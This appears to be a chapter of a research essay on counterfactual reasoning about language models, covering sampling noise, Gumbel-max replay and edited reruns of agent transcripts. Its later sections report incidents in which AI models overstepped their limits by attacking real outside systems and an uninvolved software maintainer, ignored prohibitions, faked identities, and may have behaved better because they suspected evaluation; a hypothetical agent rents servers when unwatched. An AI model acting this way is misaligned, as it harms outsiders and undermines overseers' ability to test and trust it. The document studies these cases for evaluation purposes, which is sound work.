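In some settings the experimenter can record a choice before overriding it. The developer could write down whether each run would ordinarily get permission, then assign permission by coin flip. Among the runs marked "restricted" that received permission anyway, the developer could count how many contain attempts. In the example with logs, that share is 40%. It belongs to the third rung because it concerns what would happen with permission in runs that would ordinarily have lacked it, but this experiment can still measure it.

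In other settings the experimenter can edit the signal through which one mechanism receives the value of a variable. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe auditors who suspect that an automated system issues speeding tickets partly because of a car's color. Giving drivers cars of random colors wouldn't isolate the system's response to color, since other road users may react to a red car and so affect its speed. The auditors instead change the color in the video footage, which changes the color the system detects without affecting the driving.

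The same method could work for the server agent. An engineer could edit the notice the agent receives about whether it has permission, while the provider continues to apply the real setting. This requires the notice to be the agent's only source of information about its permission. If the agent can also query the provider, the provider's answer will contradict the edited notice.

Such measurements can improve decisions, which partly answers Dawid. In a simulated example, a person chooses each evening between using a social media platform on a phone or on a desktop computer, and the platform exploits her habits. She stays within her time limit on 65% of evenings if she follows her inclination and 70% if she ignores it. If she notes her inclination first and then picks the device that works best for someone with that inclination, she reaches 75%. She reaches 80% if she also logs in on a randomly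 chosen device to see which advertisements appear before deciding how to spend the evening. Raghavan and Bareinboim designed the example to show this advantage, so it shows that third-rung data can be useful, but not how often they will be.

### What remains out of reach

We can check whether a distribution is realizable with the best possible equipment by listing its outcomes and every variable that influences them, then noting the conditions under which each must take its value. If the same variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can draw samples from the distribution, because the variable's mechanism would have to run twice for one case.

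The developer's recorded choice passes this test because the developer makes one decision and the agent then acts once, with permission. The quiet run fails because we would need to see, in the same run, whether the agent makes an attempt without permission and whether it makes one with permission. The share that we could only place between 12.5% and 37.5% is therefore not realizable, and Dawid's objection holds in this case.

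Indirect methods don't avoid this problem. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that if a quantity is not realizable even in principle, no combination of realizable data and a causal graph can identify it. The probability of sufficiency is one of their examples, though better data can still narrow its bounds. When the developer has only two options, the logs and an ordinary experiment already give the 40% figure, so recording the developer's choices adds nothing. With three or more levels of permission, those sources generally don't determine the corresponding figure for each level, and recording the choices can give a tighter range.

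In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim make a related distinction between assumptions. Experiments can in principle refute an assumption about realizable distributions, but not one that concerns only third-rung distributions that are not realizable. Monotonicity is a mixed case, since some combinations of data refute it but none can confirm it.

Different systems allow different experiments. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, require researchers to state which experiments they can perform, because a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition and still be impossible to test. For the server agent, researchers would have to state whether engineers can record the developer's choice before overriding it, and whether they can change what the agent reads without changing what the provider does.

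The rule that each mechanism runs only once per case is an assumption. It is more likely to hold for patients than for software, because a developer may be able to restart a language model from a saved state and reuse the same sampling noise.

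## Counterfactuals about a language model's output and its sampling noise

A developer can run one language model on two versions of a prompt. The second run may not show what the first would have produced with the changed prompt, because chance can affect which words are chosen. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, picks one token. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice.

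At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token. The output is then a function of the prompt, and there is no noise to carry over, so a rerun on the altered prompt gives the counterfactual output. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), says that everyone agrees about this case, though he adds that temperature zero makes a model deterministic only "approximately". (Rounding differences between two runs can still tip a near-tie.)

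Rerunning a model at temperature zero doesn't show what it would have done at a higher temperature. Suppose that at its normal temperature a model refuses the actual prompt with probability 0.6 and an altered prompt with probability 0.3, and that it refused the actual prompt on this run. If the choice between refusing and complying comes down to a single token, then at temperature zero the model always refuses the actual prompt and never refuses the altered one. The temperature-zero results suggest that it would certainly have complied with the altered prompt, even though it refuses that prompt 30% of the time at its normal temperature.

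### One refusal, three answers

To find the probability that the model would still have refused, we need a rule relating the noise in the imagined run to the noise in the actual one. Let V be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose the model refuses the actual prompt when V is below 0.6.

One rule compares the same V with the new threshold, so the model refuses the altered prompt when V is below 0.3. Since the model refused the original prompt, V was below 0.6, and half of that range lies below 0.3. A second rule draws a new number, which makes the actual refusal irrelevant. A third keeps the same V but reverses the direction, so the model refuses the altered prompt when V is 0.7 or more, which is impossible because V was below 0.6.

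| Rule for the noise | Refuses both | Refuses only the actual prompt | Refuses only the altered prompt | Refuses neither | Would still have refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same number, new threshold | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| New number | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| Same number, reversed | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

In every row the refusal rates are 0.6 for the actual prompt and 0.3 for the altered one, so we can't use ordinary runs to tell the rules apart, just as we couldn't for the threshold and reversal models. If the model refused the actual prompt, the probability that it would have refused the altered one could be anything from 0 to 0.5, given these rates. If it had complied with the actual prompt, that probability would be 0, 0.3 or 0.75 under the three rules.

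With software, though, developers write the sampler and can read its code. A developer who saved the sampling noise V can reuse it with the altered prompt and get a definite yes-or-no answer about that run.

### The order of the vocabulary

A standard sampler lists the vocabulary in a fixed order and assigns each token an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the token's probability. It returns the token whose interval contains V. If "refuse" and "comply" were single tokens, the answer under this sampler would be 0.5, whichever token came first.

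But a model can refuse in different words. Suppose it begins its refusal of the actual prompt with "Sorry", its refusal of the altered prompt with "Unfortunately", and any compliant answer with "Sure". If the list is in the order "Sorry", "Sure", "Unfortunately", then "Sorry" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6 on the actual prompt, and "Sure" covers those from 0 to 0.7 on the altered prompt. Every number that led to a refusal now leads to "Sure", so the probability that the model would still have refused is 0. Moving "Unfortunately" ahead of "Sure" raises that probability to 0.5. An ordinary sampler can therefore produce the reversed rule, and whether it does may depend on the order of the list, which nobody chose with refusals in mind.

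*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four outcomes whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The second outcome occurred under the original probabilities. Under the new ones, the third would have occurred if the outcomes are listed in numerical order, but the fourth would have occurred if the last two are swapped. The first answer is strange because the third outcome became less likely while the second's probability stayed the same.

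### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max method

To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pᵢ be the actual probability of outcome i and pᵢ′ its probability after the change. If i occurred, then another outcome j could not have occurred in its place when

pᵢ′ / pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′ / pⱼ

So the outcome can change only to one whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the original outcome's. In the refusal example, the factor is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for refusing and 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 for complying, so a run that refused might have complied on the altered prompt, but a run that complied would certainly still have complied. Oberst and Sontag prove that, with two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that narrowed the range for the quiet run to one value. Here it gives a probability of 0.5 that a run that refused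 would have complied.

Stability alone doesn't determine the answer when there are more outcomes, so they also chose a particular sampler that satisfies it, known as Gumbel-max:

1. For each possible outcome, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u), which is called Gumbel noise.
2. Add g to the logarithm of that outcome's probability.
3. Choose the outcome with the highest total.

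This procedure selects each outcome with exactly the right probability. To get a counterfactual, we keep every g and use the new probabilities. With two outcomes, the model refuses the actual prompt when the noise for refusing exceeds the noise for complying by more than log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. It refuses the altered prompt when the difference is more than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference exceeds the first threshold in 60% of draws and the second in 30%, so half of the draws that produce a refusal of the actual prompt also produce one for the altered prompt. If the two refusals begin with different words, as in the "Sorry" example, the share falls to about 40%, because the noise for "Unfortunately" did not affect the actual choice.

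### Replaying texts with the same noise

Two research groups independently applied this method to language models. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) builds it into the sampler. The algorithm saves the state of the random number generator at every position, which takes far less memory than saving the noise for the whole vocabulary. When someone changes a word, the algorithm keeps the text before it and inserts the new word. At each later position it recomputes the probabilities, regenerates the old noise and picks the token with the highest total. Restarting from the same random seed isn't enough, because the new input contains a different number of tokens and the noise would fall on the wrong positions.

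In one demonstration, a model had written a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magical island and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used new sampling noise. When they reused the original noise, it followed the original story for several sentences, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Changing the name altered the model's probabilities enough to make the sad ending happy.

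Chatzi and colleagues also looked for bias by having a model invent census records, then changing a person's sex and reusing the noise. The invented men and women had the same median income. But most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Comparing medians would have missed this pattern. The individual comparisons depend on the choice of Gumbel noise, though, and the researchers say other samplers that satisfy stability are worth testing.

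*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for a developer who hasn't saved the noise. At each position, the developer draws a plausible total of score plus noise for the chosen token and lower totals for all the others, then subtracts each token's score to get a possible value for its noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts.

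They also used the method to study changes to the model instead of changes to the prompt. In one experiment, they edited the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. In 75 texts that had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one text, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. In continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the typical edit distance (a measure of how much of the text changed) was 10–15%, and other ways of modifying a model had larger side effects. A developer could run the same comparison to see whether a fix for one bad behavior had changed other behaviors.

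Both groups need a reason to prefer Gumbel noise, and the data can't provide one. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score and picks the highest total, the noise has to be Gumbel when there are more than two tokens. They say they rely on this kind of sampler because of precedent, since economists and psychologists have long modelled human choice this way. Precedent is a reasonable basis for a convention, but if a developer used a different sampler, it doesn't show how the deployed model would have answered.

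### A model with no noise variables

Beckers removes the noise variables. In his nondeterministic causal models, each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes, and no hidden variable determines its value. From a run, we learn only that these causes had this effect on this occasion. When we imagine a change, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs. Otherwise, we draw a new value from its distribution.

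His theorem applies this rule to language models. For any altered prompt x\* that differs from the actual prompt x, and any actual output y,

P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*)

The probability that the output would have been y\*, given what actually happened, equals the ordinary probability of y\* on the altered prompt. This is because every token depends directly on all the text before it, including the whole prompt. Once the prompt changes, no token has the same causes as before, so we draw them all afresh. For the refusal, this probability is 0.3, and anyone with access to the model can estimate it by running the altered prompt many times.

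Pearl's three rungs therefore give the same numbers for changes of prompt, although Beckers stresses that the claims still differ in meaning. This doesn't conflict with the theorem that experiments almost never determine third-rung answers, because that theorem concerns models that put all the randomness in background variables. Beckers uses a different kind of model, though no experiment could show that it is the right kind.

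Beckers illustrates the advantage with a model that answers yes or no. Suppose it answers yes with probability p on the actual prompt and a higher probability q on the altered one, and that it answered yes on the actual prompt. With a background variable, we can assume that no run would give yes on both prompts, so the answer on the altered prompt would certainly have been no. Or we can assume that every run that gives yes on the actual prompt would also give yes on the altered one, so the answer would certainly have been yes. Beckers concludes that the probability that the model would have answered yes on the altered prompt is entirely unbounded.

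That is correct only when p + q is at most 1, because above 1 some runs must give yes on both prompts. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.6, the probability that the answer would have been no can be anywhere from 0 to 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, at least 30% of runs give yes on both prompts, so that probability is at most (1 − 0.7) / 0.6 = 0.5. In his own model, the probability of yes is q in either case.

Beckers's rule has an awkward consequence for prompt edits that don't change the model's probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model for a random number from 1 to 1,000, it answers 417, and adding "please" to the request would have left every probability the same. Under Beckers's rule, the probability that the model would still have answered 417 with "please" added is one in a thousand, while under counterfactual stability it is 1. Many people who think that Morgenbesser's coin would still have landed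 heads will prefer the second answer. Beckers's rule can also give heads for the coin, since the bet isn't a cause of how the coin lands. But the whole prompt is a direct cause of every token, so no edit to the prompt is irrelevant under his rule.

### Which noise belongs to the model

Since a computer's random numbers usually come from a seed, one might object that the noise is real and should be included. Beckers calls this the literal interpretation. It requires modeling the random number generator and whatever sets its seed, which might be the time of day. The answer to "What would the model most likely have answered to the other prompt?" could then change completely if we added "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday". He points out that computer scientists normally interpret programs that use randomness by their probability distributions and ignore how the machine produces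 the random numbers.

Beckers objects to the Gumbel-max method on several grounds. It treats the sampler as part of the causal model, yet assumes that a developer can replace the sampler without changing the language model. It also tends to preserve the original output, which doesn't help someone looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different output. And Gumbel noise constrains the counterfactual more than stability requires. In an example Beckers takes from other researchers, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. The probabilities then change to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A fresh draw gives the first and third outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which is compatible with stability, but Gumbel-max gives them 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers sees nothing in the actual outcome that justifies this shift.

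For people who want stability without Gumbel noise, he suggests ruling out the outcomes that stability forbids and drawing again from the rest. In the refusal example, this method gives the wrong overall refusal rate. A run that refused the original prompt would refuse the altered one with probability 0.3, and a run that complied would never refuse it. The average over all runs is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18, but the model actually refuses the altered prompt in 30% of runs. The probabilities for individual runs should average to the observed rate, as they do for a plain rerun and for Gumbel-max, where the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

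For most safety claims, the plain rerun seems the better choice. If a developer replaced the sampler with another that had the same output distributions, users and assessors would observe no difference in the model's behavior. Yet answers about individual runs could change from "it would have refused" to "it would have complied". We learn little about the model's dispositions from a claim that depends on the sampler in this way. An investigator who replays an incident with an edited prompt should therefore run it many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

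Shared noise is still useful for comparing prompts or models. Suppose an assessor estimates the difference between the two refusal rates from pairs of runs. With separate noise, the variance of the difference in one pair is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45. With a shared threshold, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the assessor needs fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision. The estimate is valid whichever sampler the deployed model uses, because it concerns only the two rates and not any single run.

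### Actions with the same meaning

Reusing the sampling noise for each token can preserve the agent's choice of token without preserving the behavior that token represented. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. A token-level method raises the probability of "2" because the agent picked "2" before, which makes a cautious agent more likely to act recklessly.

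They add a variable for what the action means in its context, such as whether it is courageous. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the meaning of the actual action.
2. Use that noise to find the probability of each meaning in the new situation.
3. Choose among the actions available there, favoring those with the more probable meanings.

The method needs only samples from the model, so it works without access to the weights, though it takes many samples.

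In one test, the researchers altered GPT2-XL's internal activations to make biographies of men read more like biographies of women, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-level method. In another test, they changed the last token of a prompt and checked whether the emotion in the continuation changed. For a small Llama model, it changed in 5% of cases with their method and 37% with the token-level method. These figures were 41% and 67% when another language model, rather than the researchers, chose the categories.

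These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers built the method to preserve the chosen category and then measured how well it did so. Preserving the category could also mislead a safety assessor. Suppose the category is "takes more than the task needs", and the agent took nothing extra in the actual run. The method will tend to raise the probability that the agent takes nothing extra in the imagined run too. This makes an assumption about how stable the agent's character is, which is often what the assessor is trying to find out.

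Comparing outputs by meaning also requires choosing a rule for the noise. In the refusal example, "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" now count as the same act, so the order of the vocabulary no longer matters. But the answer still depends on how the noise behind "refuse" carries over to the counterfactual, and it can again be 0.5, 0.3 or 0.

### The environment and other people

An agent's actions also affect things outside the model, where the developer may have saved nothing. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies a language model that configures a mobile phone network. An operator makes a request, the model turns it into settings, the network responds, and the model writes a report. The operator may then wonder what report a different request would have produced.

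Only the model's Gumbel noise is recorded, so Farzaneh and colleagues estimate the network's noise with a simulator. They train a neural network to infer which conditions would explain the response that the operator saw. They then replay the model with its old noise and the new request, and run the simulator with the new settings under the inferred conditions. In 100 test cases, a language model judged which of three reports was closest to the correct one. It chose theirs in 92 cases, a fresh run on the actual network in 8, and a fresh simulation in none.

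So a plain rerun, even on the network itself, can be the wrong way to answer a question about the environment. Each phone's signal strength was a fact about that occasion and would have been the same if the operator had worded the request differently. The argument for ignoring a sampler's random numbers doesn't apply to facts like this.

The researchers could check their answers only because the "real" network was itself an emulator, which they reran with the same random seed. Their method can also produce a set of reports that is guaranteed, with a chosen probability, to contain at least one adequate answer. But this requires a collection of cases in which the correct counterfactual report is known, which an operator of a physical network doesn't have. The researchers leave longer interactions and settings with several agents to future work.

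A wrong model of the environment can also make the answers badly wrong. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simulator of patients with sepsis. They used 1,000 simulated cases to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment, but deliberately hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status. According to this model, about 10% of the cases were patients who died but would have survived under a new treatment policy, but the new policy was actually worse than the simulated doctors' policy. In one of these cases, it would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactuals were useful because a doctor could compare them with the patient's chart and see what the model lacked.

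Suppose a developer has saved the weights, the full text and all the random numbers from a restricted run of the server agent. An engineer changes the notice about permission and replays the run, and the agent's next message is an order for an extra server. Given that sampler, the replay shows what the agent would have written up to and including the order. If the provider's system was a test environment, the engineer may be able to restore it too and continue the replay past the order.

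But suppose a member of staff would have had to approve the order. Nobody has a saved state for that person, who never saw an order in the actual run. If staff approve 80% of similar orders, an assessor can estimate a probability of about 0.8 that this one would have gone through. Knowing more about the model's weights or noise doesn't improve that estimate. The assessor would have to learn more about the person, such as how busy they were that afternoon and whether they usually read such requests before approving them.

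## Testing the claim on current models

If a developer has the full text of an agent's run, an engineer can test a counterfactual about the agent by editing the text and letting the model continue. This takes four steps:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before the action in question.
2. Change one thing that the model sees.
3. Rerun the model many times from the edited text and many times from the original text.
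4. Compare how often the action occurs in the two sets.

For the restricted server agent, an engineer might edit the notice about permission and leave everything about monitoring unchanged. If the agent tries to rent extra servers in 3 of 200 unedited reruns and 60 of 200 edited ones, the edit has raised the rate from 1.5% to 30%.

This second-rung result estimates how often the agent makes an attempt under an intervention on the notice, given the same preceding text, not what the actual run would have contained. It also applies only to runs that reach the chosen point, because an agent that has worked on a plan for fifty turns may behave differently from one that has just started.

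### Edited reruns of real incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The models often wrote in their chain of thought (the reasoning a model produces before it acts) that everything they could reach was simulated or part of the exercise. Anthropic edited the transcripts of three of the incidents and reran them to find out whether these beliefs explained the attacks.

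| Model | Edit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No clear change in how often it acted outside its sandbox |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was live and public | Original plan dropped in every rerun, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged the target in 67% of reruns, against 69% without the edit |
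| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly reading without changing anything |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Across the three Opus 4.7 results, more evidence that the target was a real company made no difference, because the model already described it as one. The model had also assumed that it was authorized to attack, and edits that contradicted this assumption did make a difference. An equation for the model's behavior would therefore need a variable for apparent authorization, but these reruns give no reason to include one for further evidence that the target was real.

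For Mythos 5, the edits count against the explanation that its own reasoning suggests. At one of the two points tested, adding signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. These reruns therefore don't support the claim "if it had noticed that the internet might be real, it would have stopped". The claim "if it had been told outright that the host was real, it would have dropped that plan" fits every rerun in which it was told this. In a report, "if it had known" could mean either claim.

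Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding text. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them during the incident. Anthropic concludes that the context biased the model's reading of the evidence. That is plausible, but the comparison changed more than the context, because the copies also had to answer a question that nobody had asked the original.

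The timing of an edit can matter as much as its content. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. The antecedent of "It would have stopped if reminded" therefore needs to include when the reminder is given.

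### The model that stopped

In one incident, an internal research model broke into a third party's system, recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. This seemed reassuring because it suggested that the model stops when it realizes it is harming someone real.

Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns.

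| What the engineers changed | Reruns in which the model backed off |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| The company's details, to look fictitious | 0% |
| Opening of the model's reasoning, with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Opening of the model's reasoning, saying the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Opening of the model's reasoning, saying the situation was real | 100% |

The company's name mattered, since the model never stopped without it. But the name was far from sufficient, and the model stopped in the actual run largely by chance. Comparing the edited reruns with that single run, instead of with unedited reruns, would have made the normal rate of stopping appear to be 100%.

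The neutral statement controls for the effect of editing the model's reasoning. Starting the reasoning with this statement raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, although its words favored neither answer, so the fair comparison for the 100% figure is 14%. The 100% figure also doesn't show what effect evidence would have had, because the engineers wrote the conclusion into the model's reasoning and skipped the step where it had been going wrong.

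How worrying is 5.5%? Suppose that the model has the same chance of backing off in every stretch of ten actions, independently of the others. After twenty stretches, the chance that it has stopped is

1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68

But if 5.5% of continuations stop early and the rest never do, the chance after twenty stretches is still 5.5%. Anthropic says it doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. Longer reruns would help tell them apart.

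The options given in the transcript also affected what the model did. Anthropic added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, then reran the model from the point where the original target went down. The model quit within four turns every time. The claim that "it would have carried on" is therefore about a model with no clear way to give up.

Anthropic lists several weaknesses of the method. The edits and simulated tool responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The reruns also keep the model's earlier actions, so some of the bad behavior may be a continuation of earlier bad behavior. Because other language models graded most of the results, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than the absolute rates.

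Inherited text is a bigger problem when the engineers switch models. Anthropic also ran two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from points in the old transcripts. They mostly behaved better, although Opus 5 almost never backed off when started from one point in the research model's transcript. These reruns test how a model would continue if it started partway through another model's attack. A newer model acting from the beginning might never have got that far, or might have got there by a path that left it more committed.

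### The UK investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, also had an incident in July 2026, while testing Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test.

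*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's reruns of that case. When a transcript gets too long, the model continues from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model resume the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns with simulated tool responses and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. Each model resumed the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 runs.

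With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. These counts include runs where it only prepared an attack.

The observed rate was 12% (3 in 25), but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 31%. The researchers also varied the number of clarifications and picked them at random, so the results can show that more information didn't help, but not which piece changed the model's answers. They started from an edited summary, in which they had already replaced misleading words such as "personas", used for the people under attack.

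Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not in the others. An assessor who asks a model what it would do, or whether something would be wrong, therefore learns how it answers and has to check separately whether its actions agree.

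AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common the behavior was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
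| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but only one of them looks like a model that would not attack if able to. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it couldn't see a way to succeed, so its zero says little about what it would do with an easier route. This is the old confusion between "cannot" and "would not", and the final column is the only part of the table that reveals it. (The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.)

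In a similar exercise, Anthropic found at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 figures are far above AISI's 1% and 0.3%. But Anthropic counted milder acts, such as faking an identity, and its automated auditor tried to draw out bad behavior. Neither organization's figure is the single rate for Opus 5, because the tests differ in both the antecedent (the conditions the model faced) and the consequent (the acts that counted as harmful).

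### Why the newer models did better

Both organizations found that the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated.

Anthropic's case for training rests partly on an experiment in which it took a saved copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more exercises on respecting limits. In some of these, the task was impossible and only accepting failure was rewarded. Graders scored each version for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 for the saved copy, 2.8 after the extra exercises, and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which Anthropic trained without them. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

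That experiment is valuable because it intervenes on training itself, which is rare. It is good evidence that Mythos 5 would have scored better with the extra exercises, but weaker evidence about why Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behave better, since those models differ from Mythos 5 in many other ways.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment. Both explanations could be partly right, and they could be hard to separate within Anthropic's experiment because exercises on respecting limits might also teach a model to recognize such exercises. A lower score would then partly reflect how well the model recognizes a test.

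### When a planted opportunity is not an intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward set out when an act I counts as an intervention on X for the purpose of finding X's effect on Y:

1. I causes X.
2. I overrides X's other causes, so that X's value depends on I alone.
3. I affects Y only by way of X.
4. I is independent of any other cause of Y that works by a route that bypasses X.

Suppose an engineer plants an opportunity by giving the server agent permission and telling it that nobody is watching. The third condition fails if the agent finds this suspicious. Let E be 1 when the agent suspects a test, and suppose that suspicion makes it behave:

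Y = A(1 − M)(1 − E)G

In an ordinary trusted deployment, E is 0, so an agent with the disposition gives Y = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The planted opportunity sets A to 1 and M to 0 as intended, but it also sets E to 1, so Y = 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The engineer has performed do(A=1, M=0, E=1) but may report it as do(A=1, M=0).

The other conditions can fail too. The second fails if the agent can check its permission with the provider, because an edited notice doesn't override the real setting. The fourth fails if engineers plant opportunities mainly in hard tasks, where an agent has more use for extra servers anyway.

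Let p be the share of runs in which the agent has the disposition, and let s be the probability that a planted opportunity makes the agent suspicious, independently of the disposition. The observed rate of extra renting is then p(1 − s). If that rate is 10%, p is about 10% when s is 2%, 18% when s is 45%, and 100% when s is 90%. If s is 100%, the observed rate is zero whatever the value of p.

Measuring s is difficult. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned testing alignment. The first figure misses suspicions that the model didn't write down, and the second may include some that the question prompted. UK AISI had the same difficulty when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Neither of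 the two models it discusses did so unprompted, but UK AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Suspicion can also raise the rate, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nothing it does there can hurt anyone. In Anthropic's exercise, the model correctly treated something about the situation as fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate could be higher or lower than its rate in a real exercise.

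Discarding all such runs would be a mistake, though, because models in the real incidents also said, wrongly, that their targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in its internal deployment traffic. If a model sometimes reaches this belief in real use, the belief is part of how it ordinarily behaves. The distortion in a test comes from the belief arising more or less often there than in real use.

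Researchers can look for the second route by varying the opportunity and the signs of testing separately, which gives four conditions. If the agent behaves differently when only the signs of testing change, the planted opportunity probably affected its behavior in some way besides providing an opportunity. *SysAdmin* varied one such sign, the notice about reviewers, and kept the models' permissions the same. A null result is less conclusive, because the agent may be responding to signs that the experiment did not vary.

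### Dispositions that vanish when tested

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before language models existed. C. B. Martin argued that dispositions can't be defined by simple counterfactuals, such as defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. He used cases in which a disposition disappears in the conditions that would reveal it, which are called finkish. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) later gave the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and resolves to make it strong the instant anyone strikes it, so the glass is fragile now even though it would not break if struck.

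Lewis replied by changing the counterfactual. Roughly, we should ask what would happen if someone struck the glass *and* it kept, for long enough, the intrinsic property that makes it fragile. If the blow and that property would together cause the glass to break, it is fragile.

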